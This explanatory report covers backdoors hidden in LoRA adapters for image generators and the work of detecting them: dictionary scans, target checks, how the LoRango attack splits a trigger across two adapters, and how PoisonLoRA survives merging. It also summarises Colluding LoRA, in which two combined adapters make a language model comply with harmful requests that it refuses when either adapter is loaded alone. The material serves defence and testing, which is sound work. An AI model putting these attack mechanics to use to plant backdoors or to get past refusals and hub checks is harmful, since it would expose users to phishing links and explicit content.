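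False alarms are likely too, because a legitimate adapter that teaches the model a special sense of "storm harbour" would also pull that phrase away from "harbour". A large drop is therefore a good reason to generate twenty pictures with the phrase and look at them.

### Scanning the whole dictionary

Liu and Zhang's program, TokenScanner, measures how strongly an adapter reacts to each entry in the tokenizer's dictionary. It works without a list of phrases, generated images, or a guess about the trigger or target.

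Multiplying an adapter's change to a weight matrix, ΔW, by the text vectors of different words can reveal a trigger. Each time the trigger appears in a training caption, ΔW moves a little along the trigger's text vector h. After many repetitions, ΔW is roughly a column of numbers times hᵀ, so its product with another word's vector is proportional to how well that vector lines up with h. The trigger produces the largest response, closely related words produce large ones, and unrelated words produce small ones. The effect weakens when fewer training captions contain the trigger.

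The program places each token w in four templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and computes for every cross-attention layer

‖ΔW_K h(w)‖ · ‖ΔW_V h(w)‖,

where ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the adapter's changes to the key and value matrices and the bars stand for the length of a vector. The token's score is the median of these products. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, the program measures how far each token's code moves when the adapter is loaded. The templates matter a great deal. With bare tokens, the program detected only 59% of the backdoored adapters.

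High scores alone don't prove that a file has a backdoor, since an adapter that trained for a long time reacts strongly to everything. Liu and Zhang therefore divide the sum of the five highest scores for the denoising network by the sum of the twenty highest. If all twenty are equal, the ratio is 0.25. If five words score 10 and the other fifteen score 1, it is 50/65, or 0.77. The program flags the file if its ratio is higher than those of about 90% of 200 presumably clean adapters.

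The test covered 840 adapters with planted backdoors, 120 for each of seven kinds of attack, and 840 popular public adapters that Liu and Zhang treated as clean. The program flagged 96.6% of the backdoored adapters and 11% of the public ones. A scan took 0.4 seconds for adapters that change only the denoising network and 3.4 seconds for others, excluding model loading. This evidence is far stronger than the evidence for semantic probing, although it comes from a single team and almost entirely from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

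When Liu and Zhang trained clean adapters with the same settings as the poisoned ones, the program flagged none of them, so the 11% false alarm rate seems to come from the variety of public files. A few of the public adapters may also have contained hidden behaviour, since popularity was the only evidence that they were clean. A stricter threshold lowered the false alarm rate to 5% and the detection rate to 84%.

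If one in 1,000 adapters on a hub had a backdoor, then among 100,000 uploads the program would flag about 97 of the 100 backdoored files and about 10,900 clean ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged files would have a backdoor.

For a user testing one file, the list of high-scoring words solves most of this problem. The trigger, or a piece of it, ranked first in 89% of the backdoored adapters and among the top five in 99%. A tester can generate ten images for each of the top five words in about four minutes and check them. The file's own activation word will probably be on the list, which is no cause for concern if its images match what the file's page advertises.

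Those five words are worth checking even when the file passes. Of the adapters made with VillanDiffusion, the method that puts a trigger at the end of the prompt, the program flagged only 80%, but the trigger was among the top five words in 98%.

On Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two newer generators, the scan worked when the trigger was the string "sks" or replaced a Latin letter with an identical-looking Greek or Cyrillic one. It did poorly with the string "pass=9071" because more than 900 neighbouring tokens also reacted, so the five-against-twenty ratio no longer stood out. Liu and Zhang restored detection by comparing the top 1,000 tokens instead, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know to change this setting. Liu and Zhang report no results for SDXL or FLUX, and they didn't test an attacker who trained against the scan.

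Liu and Zhang also adapted the method for services already using a file. It scores each word of an incoming prompt and compares the highest score with those of 1,000 harmless prompts. This version also works on checkpoints, because the program can subtract the original model's weights to recover the changes. Across 15 attack settings, it caught 96% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless ones, taking about a millisecond per prompt. It caught only 69% and 76% of the prompts for the two kinds of MasqLoRA adapter, because the legitimate activation word also produces a strong response and raises the detection threshold.

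Research on language models has gone further than research on image generators towards judging an adapter by its weights alone. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe each adapter by 20 numbers, five statistics for each of four attention matrices, and train a simple classifier on clean and poisoned examples. The classifier made no errors on unseen adapters for three small language models. Training it requires labelled poisoned adapters, which nobody has collected from image-model hubs, and it doesn't suggest a trigger word to test.

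### Checking an adapter for one known target

Sometimes the tester has a particular target in mind. A brand may worry about its logo, or a news service about a politician's face. Yuan and colleagues developed PAIA for this case, a method that starts from a few pictures of the suspected target.

The program adds noise to these pictures and measures how well the model predicts the noise, with and without the adapter. If the adapter has learned the target, it should improve the prediction more for these pictures than for unrelated ones. The tester doesn't know the right prompt, and a wrong one could spoil the comparison. Prompts matter most in the early denoising steps, so for those steps the program keeps the base model's cross-attention weights and applies only the adapter's other changes. A separate program estimates the normal range of errors from 100 unrelated pictures and reports a target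 whose errors fall outside it.

PAIA was right in 92% of the celebrity checks and 92% of the cartoon checks. Yuan and colleagues also report accuracy above 90% on 690 Civitai models covering celebrities, cartoons, video games and films. An advantage for finding backdoors is that the search starts from the target and needs no trigger. However, PAIA can check only the targets the tester supplies. It might also miss an attack such as MasqLoRA, which redirects a trigger to something the base model can already draw, because the adapter may learn almost nothing new about the target.

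### Judging specialization without making images

Some material, including sexual images of children, is unlawful to generate or collect. In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn published a method intended to let hubs detect adapters trained to produce such images, without generating any or collecting examples.

Their method, Gaussian probing, starts the adapted model from random noise with no prompt and runs it for 30 denoising steps. At each step the program records the numbers inside one or more chosen layers, and it stops before the decoder would turn the result into a picture. It repeats this with up to 1,024 different blocks of noise and averages everything:

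Φ = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(νⱼ),

where νⱼ is one of m blocks of noise, T is the number of steps and H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the recorded response at step t. Φ is a fixed-length summary of how the adapter bends the model's internal behaviour. A simple linear classifier then learns from labelled examples which summaries belong to ordinary adapters and which to explicit ones.

To test it on real uploads, Suriyakumar and colleagues collected 1,118 SDXL adapters from Civitai. They report 493 ordinary and 525 explicit adapters, which add up to 1,018, so at least one of the figures is wrong. They found the ordinary adapters through Civitai's filtered site and the explicit ones with sexual search terms, then checked both groups by running a classifier on their gallery images.

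The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen explicit adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gaussian probing scored 0.924, and a classifier that used the raw weights scored 0.920. The raw-weight classifier relied partly on the overall size of the weights. The explicit adapters had a median rank of 64, against 32 for the ordinary ones, and were trained at higher learning rates. Rescaling every layer to the same overall size lowered the raw-weight classifier's score to 0.832 and raised Gaussian probing's to 0.943.

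Organisations with legal authority held the adapters in the illegal category, and the researchers never possessed them. The classifier identified all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It wrongly put fewer than 1% of ordinary adapters in this category for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX.1-dev, where security restrictions limited the team to four blocks of noise. Finding 18 out of 18 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 85%. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the groups are separable and decline to claim near-perfect detection in practice.

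None of this shows that the method could find a backdoor. Suriyakumar and colleagues define their task as deciding whether an adapter was trained directly on a given kind of material, and they exclude harm that arises from combining adapters or merging models. Their explicit examples came from searches for openly explicit adapters, which change nearly everything the model draws, whereas a backdoored harbour adapter has mostly learned to draw harbours. The method takes its measurements without a prompt, so the trigger is absent and the backdoor stays inactive. The extra weights might still shift the averages a little, but nobody has tested whether the classifier could detect this.

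The method also misses backdoors whose target is a logo or a politician's face, because the classifier recognises only the categories in its training examples. A positive result for the ink-drawing adapter would mean that the file is mislabelled, which is worth knowing but is a different fault from a hidden trigger.

### Reading a clean result

Each test covers only some triggers. The percentages in the table are the shares of backdoored adapters that Liu and Zhang flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

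| Trigger | Generating with varied words | Phrase pairs in the text encoder | Dictionary scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective beside the advertised concept | Finds it if the word is on the list | Probably finds it if the pair is on the list | 100% |
| Common word such as "sportswear" | Finds it if the word is on the list | Misses it if the encoder is unchanged | 96% |
| Phrase at the end of the prompt | Finds it if the tester tries that position | Misses it if the encoder is unchanged | 80% |
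| Secret string | No realistic chance | No realistic chance | 100% |
| Foreign letter that looks like a Latin one | Finds it if the tester thinks of it | Finds it if the tester thinks of it | 100% |
| A second adapter | Misses it | Misses it | Untested |
| A mark in a control image | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

If a second adapter is the trigger, the tester needs to test the two together. Merging is another chance to test, because the tester still has the separate parts for comparison.

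How much a clean result should reduce suspicion of a file depends on the test. Suppose a user starts with a 1% suspicion that an adapter has a common adjective as its trigger. After 300 clean images, each made with a different adjective, the suspicion should fall to 0.88%. After two clean images for each of the 2,000 adjectives, it should fall to 0.04%. Passing the dictionary scan, which takes seconds, also lowers it to about 0.04% if the attack resembles those that Liu and Zhang tried.

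The result depends heavily on that condition. Suppose only half of the user's 1% suspicion concerns common adjectives, and the other half concerns triggers the test can't reach. Five hours of generating then lowers the total only to 0.52%, and a hundred more hours with the same adjectives could not lower it below about 0.5%, so switching to a different kind of test is more useful than repeating the same one.

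A result also applies only to the base model and strength used in the test, because the same adapter may behave differently on another base model or at a higher strength. The studio's record should therefore include these details, for example "5be0…a71c on the original Illustrious checkpoint, strength 1.0, 2,000 adjectives with two seeds each, nothing explicit, five highest-scoring words checked by eye, 9 October 2026". Someone who later hears of a new kind of trigger can then see whether the studio tried it, which they couldn't do if the entry were just "clean".

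## Loading several LoRA adapters together

The studio tested its ink-drawing adapter on its own, but users often load several adapters together, a practice known as stacking. Loading a second adapter can trigger hidden behaviour that tests of a single file can't detect.

### Why users stack adapters

Most adapters control one element of a picture. *Stylus* (2024) sorted about 76,000 public adapters, excluding those that Civitai labels as adult content, and found that 70% depict characters or celebrities, 13% change the style and 8% change clothing. Someone who wants a certain character in a certain uniform, drawn in a certain style, therefore needs three files. *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combines 22 Civitai adapters in this way to make 480 test sets of two to five adapters each. *LoRASpace* (2026) tests sets of seven and eight.

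Common software makes it easy to load several adapters together. ComfyUI's *Multiple LoRAs*, a tutorial for a popular image-generating program, shows how to chain two adapters and then suggests trying others from Civitai. Runware's *LoRAs* describes a hosting service that accepts several adapters in each request, including ones from Civitai. Civitai's *New Pricing Model for Additional Resource Usage* mentions "millions of unique combinations" on the site's own generator and gives prices for up to 12 added files per image. It also says the most popular images rarely use more than two adapters.

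The usual way to stack adapters is to add up their weight changes. With k adapters, each weight matrix W of the generator becomes

W′ = W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + … + w_kB_kA_k,

where w₁ to w_k are the adapters' strengths. The weight changes add up exactly, but their effects on the picture do not, because the network is non-linear. Suppose one step of the network multiplies two numbers, x and y, and both are 0 for a given prompt. One adapter raises x to 1 and another raises y to 1. Either adapter alone leaves the product at 0, but the two together make it 1.

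Clean adapters interfere with each other for the same reason, so a strange result from several adapters loaded together is weak evidence of an attack. Zhong and colleagues describe lost details and distorted hands as users add more adapters. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) measured the effect in a language model, where scores are easier to compare. Adding four clean adapters at full strength lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 60.3%, and halving every adapter's strength brought it back to 70.5%.

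Users should first check that every adapter was made for the base model they are using. Aharon and colleagues found that one adapter trained on the wrong version of the model accounted for nearly all of a 12-point difference in the damage they measured. They also warn that an adapter can pass this check and still contain a backdoor.

### How LoRango splits a backdoor between two files

*LoRango* describes an attack on image generators that deliberately uses the interaction between loaded adapters. The attacker publishes two adapters that each work as advertised. A user who loads both gets a picture that neither adapter produces alone, even without a special word in the prompt.

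One file, the Signature adapter, adds a faint pattern of numbers, called the code, to the generator's internal activations. The other, the Payload adapter, adds two opposite responses at the same place. Only one response depends on the code, so the two cancel until the code appears.

The attack takes place in a part of the denoising network called a GEGLU block. The block computes two sets of numbers from its input h, the values V(h) and the gates G(h), and multiplies them:

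GEGLU(h) = V(h) ⊙ GELU(G(h)).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. GELU is a curve that turns strongly negative numbers into almost 0 and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the gates control how much of each value passes through. The Payload adapter's total effect on the block is approximately

u · [GELU(b + δ) − GELU(b)],

where u is the size of the planted response, b is the normal gate level and δ is the shift that the code causes. If there is no code, δ is 0 and the two terms cancel.

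For example, let u be 10 and b be 1, and let the code be a pair of numbers. The Payload adapter multiplies the code's first number by 10 to get δ and ignores the second. Its matching Signature adapter produces the code (0.1, 0), so δ is 1. A Signature adapter made for a different Payload produces (0.004, 0.1), so δ is 0.04.

| Adapters loaded | Gate level, b + δ | Response that depends on the code | Opposite response | Total |
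|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload alone | 1.00 | 8.41 | −8.41 | 0 |
| Payload and a different Signature | 1.04 | 8.85 | −8.41 | 0.44 |
| Payload and its matching Signature | 2.00 | 19.54 | −8.41 | 11.13 |

Loaded alone, the Signature adapter writes a code that nothing in the network amplifies, so its effect stays small. Without the opposite response, the Payload adapter would add 8.41 to every picture, which would expose it.

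The cancellation works across prompts because the network rescales its activations just before the block so that they always add up to zero. The attack uses this fixed sum to keep b almost the same whatever the picture shows. It also repeats the arrangement in four to eight layers because a code in one layer is too weak. In one test, the matched pair succeeded in 46% of images with one layer, 70% with four and 99% with eight.

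Both files are ordinary LoRA adapters that standard programs load at a fixed strength. On SDXL, each has 6.4 million weights, compared with 5.8 million for its clean version, so users can't tell the two versions apart by file size.

### What LoRango achieved

The main test used 3,000 images for each condition, again with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| Adapters loaded | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
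|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| Altered Signature adapter alone | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Altered Payload adapter alone | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Either clean adapter alone | 0% | 0% |

The middle rows are more encouraging for testers than *LoRango*'s conclusion that inspecting adapters individually is insufficient. At those rates, about 8 to 14 of 300 images from one altered adapter would contain the target, while clean versions produced none in 3,000. An explicit target would probably stand out, but a tester could mistake a change of material or style for an ordinary generator error.

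A Signature adapter rarely produces the target when loaded with the wrong Payload adapter. Four matched pairs allow 12 such mismatched combinations, and only 6 of 1,200 images from them (0.50%) showed the target. With eight pairs, none of 5,600 images did, but the individual adapters differed about twice as much from their clean versions as they did with four pairs. A user who loads half of a pair with other people's adapters is therefore unlikely to see anything wrong.

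The four planted behaviours changed the main object, the overall style, the material and the structure of the scene. Each succeeded in 98 to 100 out of 100 images. *LoRango* also combined the four behaviours with six categories of disturbing content, including nudity, violence and gore, and generated 1,000 images for each combination. The success rate was at least 80% in 17 of the 24 combinations. For the style behaviour, 87.2% of images showed nudity. *LoRango* reports no clean baseline for image quality in this test, so it is uncertain how much the explicit versions damage ordinary pictures.

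The attack mostly survived normal use. The matched pairs still succeeded in 87% to 99% of images with four unrelated adapters also loaded, and the style change was the easiest to disrupt. On RealVisXL, a community checkpoint based on SDXL, the attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of images with the files unchanged. Changing the image size, the adapters' strength, the number of denoising steps and how closely the generator follows the prompt left the rate between 81% and 99%. The lowest rate came at 30 steps, the number Chen and colleagues used in their experiments.

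There is less evidence for newer generators. The rates mentioned earlier, 95% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% on FLUX.1-schnell, come from 20 images each, so the true rate on FLUX could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. The attacker also had to design the files for those models, since *LoRango* doesn't claim that one pair works across architectures.

*LoRango* tests no defences. Liu and Zhang's dictionary scan would probably miss the attack, because it looks for text triggers in the cross-attention matrices, whereas LoRango adds to the GEGLU blocks. The file's array names would show that these blocks were changed, but honest adapters may change them too.

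### The same attack in language models

Six months before LoRango, *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) demonstrated a similar attack, in which two adapters together weaken a language model's refusals of harmful requests. One adapter taught the model to write in Shakespeare's style and the other improved its mathematics. Ding trained them so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests with either one loaded alone, but comply with both loaded.

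Ding tested the pair on three small models from different companies. With either adapter loaded alone, none of the models complied with any request in one harmful set. With both loaded, they complied with 98% to 100% of the requests according to one automatic judge and 80% to 91% according to another. On a harder set, they complied with 48% to 69% with the pair and 1% to 11% with single adapters, according to the stricter judge. The models kept their scores on general knowledge.

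Combining either adapter with a benign programming adapter did not have this effect. The model complied with 16.0% of the harder requests with the programming adapter alone, 16.4% with the Shakespeare adapter added, and 4.3% with the mathematics adapter added instead. The failure therefore came from combining the Shakespeare and mathematics adapters, not from stacking adapters in general.

Ding also tried two checks that examine one adapter's weights at a time. A classifier trained on backdoored language-model adapters labelled both files harmless. A method that compares weight changes with a "safety" direction scored them between a harmless and a harmful adapter, too close to separate them reliably. These results come from language models, but they make it less likely that weight statistics alone will expose a split backdoor in an image adapter.

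An attacker could also split the behaviour among more files. One of the models complied with 60.5% of the harder requests with two adapters loaded and 65.4% with three, and a fourth added nothing. Ding suggests that two or three is the best number for an attacker, because each extra file makes it less likely that a user loads the full set.

### Counting the combinations

A hub that tests adapters one at a time needs 1,000 tests for 1,000 files. Those files form 499,500 pairs, from the formula n(n − 1)/2, and about 166 million groups of three.

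Testing a pair is easier than searching for a hidden phrase, because loading both files is the whole trigger and ordinary prompts will do. The tester generates four images from the same prompt and seed, one with neither adapter, one with each adapter alone and one with both. *LoRango* measures the effect of the combination as

both − first alone − second alone + neither.

Suppose a classifier rates how explicit each image is from 0 to 1. If the scores are 0.02 with neither adapter, 0.03 and 0.02 with each alone, and 0.91 with both, the combined effect is 0.91 − 0.03 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.88. For a harmless pair it should be near 0. The tester should repeat this with about 20 prompts. A backdoored pair that produces its target 80% of the time would do so for about 16 of them. Accidental interference between adapters usually degrades images less uniformly.

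Testing every pair is too slow for a whole hub. Generating two images for each of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 adapters would take about 52 days on the graphics card from the earlier speed test, not counting the comparison images, and each new upload would add 1,000 pairs. Testing only popular pairs doesn't help much. The most-downloaded adapter in *Stylus* accounted for only 0.5% of all downloads, so popular files make up a small part of what people use.

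A hub could save time by loading several adapters at once. A set of six contains 15 pairs, and LoRango's pairs still worked with four unrelated adapters loaded. Covering all the pairs would take at least 33,300 sets, or about three and a half days at two images per set. If a set produced an explicit image, the hub could then test its 15 pairs separately. Nobody has published a test of this approach. Stacking six adapters also distorts images, so the approach would be better at detecting explicit images than changes of style.

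The number of pairs is much smaller for a company that runs its own service, because adapters work only with compatible base models. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) analysed a commercial service with 874 adapters, which could form 381,501 pairs. But the average base model had only 19.3 adapters, and about 90% of the adapters ran on one or two base models. Nineteen adapters form 171 pairs. Generating twenty images of each pair would take a little over four hours, and a twentieth adapter would add 19 pairs. Some base models will have far more adapters than the average, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of adapters.

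### Choosing which combinations to allow

The surest way to keep stacking safe is to offer only tested combinations. A company whose customers choose from a menu of styles and characters can test every pair, and every group of three if the menu is short. But customers then lose the ability to bring their own adapters, the main attraction of services such as Runware.

A company can also restrict where adapters come from. LoRango needs the attacker's changes in both files, so it can't work if each image uses at most one outside adapter and the company made the rest. The outside adapter could still contain a backdoor of its own, which the company can test for with the methods already described. The rule also works only if the base checkpoint is clean. Requiring the two files to come from different uploaders is much weaker, because one person can open two accounts.

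Capping the number of adapters a user can load together gives limited protection. Lowering the cap from five to two reduces the number of pairs loaded at once from as many as ten to one, but LoRango needs only one pair. A cap of two would stop a backdoor split among three files, but only a cap of one stops LoRango, and that prevents users from combining adapters at all. A low cap would still disrupt little, since popular images rarely use more than two adapters, and it makes the remaining combinations easier to test.

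Another option is to use the adapters without adding their weights together. Zhong and colleagues propose LoRA Switch, which activates one adapter at a time and changes to the next every few denoising steps. Their LoRA Composite runs the network separately with each adapter at every step and averages the results. They designed both methods to improve image quality and report that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, rated the resulting images above those made by adding the weights.

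Either method should also stop LoRango, because the Signature and Payload adapters would never be active in the same pass through the network. This is an untested inference from how the attack works, and an attacker might find a code that survives in the partly finished picture from one step to the next. LoRA Composite takes more computing time with each added adapter, whereas LoRA Switch runs the network with only one adapter per step.

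A service should record the base model and the hash and strength of every adapter used for each image. If customers complain about unwanted images, the operator can then look for two adapters that appear together in most of the complaints but seldom elsewhere. Without that record, an investigator might test each adapter alone and miss a problem that appears only when the two are combined.

The task is much smaller for a home user. Five adapters form ten pairs, and generating 20 images for each takes about a quarter of an hour on the same graphics card. The user should start with adapters whose pages recommend each other, because Ding expects attackers to promote their files as a matching set. Honest creators also recommend companion files, so a recommendation is only a reason to test that pair first. Hugging Face's *Merge LoRAs* explains how to activate several adapters together without changing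 the base model, which lets the user switch each one off to compare results. It also covers fusing them into the model's weights, which the user should do only after testing the combination.

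## Merging checkpoints and adapters into a new file

Fusing an adapter into a model's weights produces a new checkpoint that works without the adapter. People also merge checkpoints or adapters with each other and upload the result as their own model. Anyone who downloads a merged model gets whatever remains of its sources and can't turn any of them off. A backdoor in one source may weaken until it stops working or carry over at full strength, depending largely on whether the merging program averaged the weights or added them.

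### Averaging and adding

Most merging methods follow one formula, which Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) set out in *BadMerging*, a study of image classifiers. It starts from a reference, usually the original checkpoint from which all the parents descend. If θ₀ stands for the reference's weights and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the parents' weights, the merge is

θ_merged = θ₀ + α₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + α₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

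Each bracket is the difference between one parent and the reference, and each α is the weight of that difference in the merge.

In an average, the α values add up to 1 (for example, 0.5 and 0.5), so the reference cancels out and leaves α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂. A user can therefore average two checkpoints without having the reference. When a program adds changes instead, the α values have no fixed total, and each can be 1. A LoRA adapter already consists of changes, with BA in place of the bracket, so fusing one into a checkpoint at its recommended strength is an addition.

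Suppose, for simplicity, that a weight is 0.50 in both the reference and the clean files, and that an attacker's file raises it to 0.60.

| Merges with a clean file | 50/50 average each time | Full-strength addition each time | Planted change left by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | All |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.600 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 0.600 | 1/32 |

Each round of averaging halves the planted change, while addition doesn't reduce it. With real files, the clean adapters would also change this weight, which might disrupt the backdoor, but the sum would still include the attacker's 0.10.

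The halving assumes that the other parent is clean and unrelated. Suppose two people each average the same poisoned checkpoint with a different clean one, and a third person averages their results. Both parents carry half of the planted change, so their average also carries half. This could easily happen on hubs, where thousands of files build on a few popular checkpoints such as Pony Diffusion. If the shared ancestor has a backdoor, averaging its descendants hardly weakens the backdoor.

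Merging two LoRA adapters can produce another adapter. The program joins the B matrices side by side and stacks the A matrices, and the product of the resulting matrices is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Two adapters of rank 8 become one of rank 16, and the new file looks like any other adapter of that rank.

### Why half the change doesn't mean half the success

Averaging a checkpoint that contains a fused adapter with its clean base gives W + 0.5BA, the same result as loading the adapter at strength 0.5. Tests of adapters at reduced strength therefore show the effect of one round of this averaging. Chen and colleagues ran such tests on their poisoned adapters, and the table gives the success rates for one of them, a line-drawing style for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

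| Strength | Brand logo | Phishing link | Sexual images | Gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94% | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 4% | 72% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0% | 48% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 0% | 2% | 16% |

The phishing link almost disappears when the adapter's strength is cut by a fifth, while the logo still appears in more than half the images when strength is cut by half. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests only 50 images per setting, but the difference between the columns is far too large to be chance. The team poisoned five adapters for each target. At half strength, sexual images still appeared in 2% to 24% of outputs, depending on the adapter, and the logo in 32% to 54%.

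The logo probably lasts longer because the base model already tends to draw it. DreamShaper, the community checkpoint in these tests, drew a Nike logo in 13.8% of images when the prompt contained "sportswear" and no adapter was loaded. The attack only has to strengthen that tendency, whereas it has to teach the model a particular web address from scratch.

Raising an adapter's strength doesn't always raise the attack's success rate. For one of the gore adapters, the rate was 100% at strength 1.2 and 6% at 1.5, where the adapter also distorted ordinary pictures. Someone who tests a parent only at the strength planned for the merge may therefore get a clean result for a file that is dangerous at another strength, and the next person to use the merge may choose that strength.

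### PoisonLoRA on two public hubs

PoisonLoRA, an attack by Chen and colleagues, has two forms, concept hijacking and task injection, which change the weights in different ways. The paper is scheduled for the CCS security conference in November 2026.

For concept hijacking, the attacker trains a look-alike of a popular adapter. The look-alike learns the advertised style from pictures made by the original, and the hidden behaviour from copies altered to show the logo or the link. For task injection, a program adjusts the adapter's cross-attention matrices without using any pictures, until the secret string gets the same response as a forbidden word. It keeps the responses to ordinary prompts nearly the same. This took 17 seconds, compared with almost five minutes to train a normal adapter. In both attacks, the program favours weights that still work after small shifts, because a victim will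 probably use a different base model or add other adapters.

The team poisoned seven popular adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, always with DreamShaper as the base model. They tested 20 combinations of adapter and target on their own computers, and each had a success rate between 85% and 100%.

They then uploaded poisoned adapters to Civitai and Liblib, set them to private, generated 100 images per setting with each site's online generator and deleted the files afterwards. They tested only the logo and the phishing link, because the sites forbid the explicit targets. Neither site flagged the files. In some tests, they replaced DreamShaper with seven other community checkpoints to imitate users who change the base model.

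| Hub and base model | Logo | Phishing link | Logo without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, DreamShaper | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Civitai, three other checkpoints | 94% to 99% | 94% to 100% | 0% |
| Liblib, DreamShaper | 100% | 88% | 18% |
| Liblib, four other checkpoints | 83% to 100% | 87% to 93% | 5% to 11% |

The attack worked on all eight checkpoints, so fusing such an adapter into a checkpoint other than the one it was trained on will most likely produce a backdoored checkpoint. However, all the adapters were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the results don't cover newer generators.

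The last column shows that the backdoor sometimes fires without its trigger. Chen and colleagues describe this accidental rate as close to zero, which was true in their own tests. But on the hubs, the logo adapter put the logo into as many as 18% of images made without the trigger, and up to 27% with some samplers (the procedures that remove noise step by step). A user who made a few dozen pictures would probably see the logo several times, though they might not think it odd on a sports shirt. The phishing link never appeared without its trigger.

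Looking at sample images doesn't help people avoid poisoned adapters when they choose ingredients for a merge. When evaluators compared images from clean and poisoned versions of the same adapter, they preferred the poisoned version in 40% to 60% of pairs. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to offer free look-alikes of popular paid adapters. They uploaded harmless look-alikes as a trial, and these gained more than 100 downloads within a day. The trial didn't track what people did with the files.

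### What the repeated-merge test measured

Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter with a clean one, then repeatedly merged the result with another clean one. The measured success rate on Civitai was 100% after two, three, four and five rounds, for both the logo and the phishing link. With 100 images per round, the true rate could be as low as about 96%. They write in their summary that the attack keeps nearly 100% success after more than five remixes, but they report no results beyond five. They didn't run this test on explicit content.

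The count of five merges may be too high. The list of merged adapters has five names, including the two that the team poisoned for the logo and the link. If the poisoned file counts as one of the five, there were four merges.

The weights in these merges matter more than the number of rounds, but Chen and colleagues say only that they used an "equal merge ratio". If they averaged equally at each round, the poisoned adapter would have ended at 1/16 or 1/32 of its strength. A success rate of 100% is then very hard to believe, because this phishing adapter had already failed in every image at half strength.

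In another test, which points to addition, they merged the same phishing adapter with one clean adapter at three ratios and tried prompts with different activation words.

| Target and ratio (poisoned : clean) | Trigger alone | With the poisoned adapter's activation word | With the clean adapter's activation word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing link, 1 : 0.66 | 82.8% | 98.6% | 87.6% |
| Phishing link, 1 : 1 | 76.0% | 97.6% | 74.0% |
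| Phishing link, 1 : 1.5 | 29.4% | 75.2% | 21.8% |
| Sexual images, 1 : 0.66 | 88.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| Sexual images, 1 : 1 | 80.4% | 83.2% | 86.6% |
| Sexual images, 1 : 1.5 | 46.4% | 48.4% | 53.2% |

Averaging the two adapters at 1:1 would have put the poisoned one at half strength, where it produced the link in 0% of images and sexual content in 8%. The merge produced them in 97.6% and 80.4%, so the program almost certainly added the two adapters, each at or near full strength. The repeated merges probably worked the same way, although five adapters at full strength would normally spoil the images, and the quality scores hardly changed.

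If so, the test shows that the planted behaviour survived the addition of several clean adapters. This is a realistic danger because adapters are usually combined by adding them. It isn't evidence that the backdoor would survive repeated averaging. Chen and colleagues didn't put an ordinary poisoned adapter through the same merges, so it's unclear how much of the survival comes from their special training and how much from the full strength.

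As with single files, the rest of the prompt affects the result. In the 1:1.5 merge, adding the poisoned adapter's activation word raised the rate for the phishing link from 29.4% to 75.2%, so a tester should include the parents' activation words in test prompts.

### The defences that Chen and colleagues tried

Chen and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a classifier that examines only an adapter's weights. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned adapters and tested it on 100 others, half of them clean. Its accuracy was at most 84% when the poisoned adapters had the same target as those in its training set, and 62% to 78% when they had a different target. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker could probably evade it by choosing a new target.

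The detailed results suggest a different weakness, which is false alarms. Except in versions that looked at a single unhelpful matrix, the classifier caught all 50 poisoned adapters in every test, including those with new targets. But at 84% accuracy it wrongly flagged 16 of the 50 clean adapters, and with new targets it flagged between 22 and 38 of them. A hub couldn't use a tool that rejects almost half of its clean uploads. The classifier might still help someone choosing between a few adapters to merge, because an adapter that passes is probably free of this attack.

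Chen and colleagues also built a search that changes short prompts step by step to find ones that make the adapter produce pictures very similar to each other but different from the base model's. It ran for more than 24 hours per adapter on a data-centre graphics card and didn't find the real trigger, although the trigger was in its vocabulary. It did find a meaningless prompt that made the phishing adapter produce blocks of text resembling the link. For the logo adapter, it found one that produced casual clothes, which is weak evidence of a backdoor. They report no run on a clean adapter, so it isn't known how often the search would wrongly raise suspicion. Liu and Zhang's dictionary scan takes seconds and usually lists the trigger itself.

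### Attacks built to survive an average

Zhang, Chi and colleagues were the first to design a backdoor specifically for merging. They worked with classifiers built on CLIP, where a small pattern on the input picture triggers a wrong label. Ordinary backdoors worked nearly every time in a single model but in fewer than 20% of cases after merging, because merging methods give each model a small weight. A plain average of N models uses 1/N, and task arithmetic, which adds every model's changes at the same fixed weight, commonly uses 0.3.

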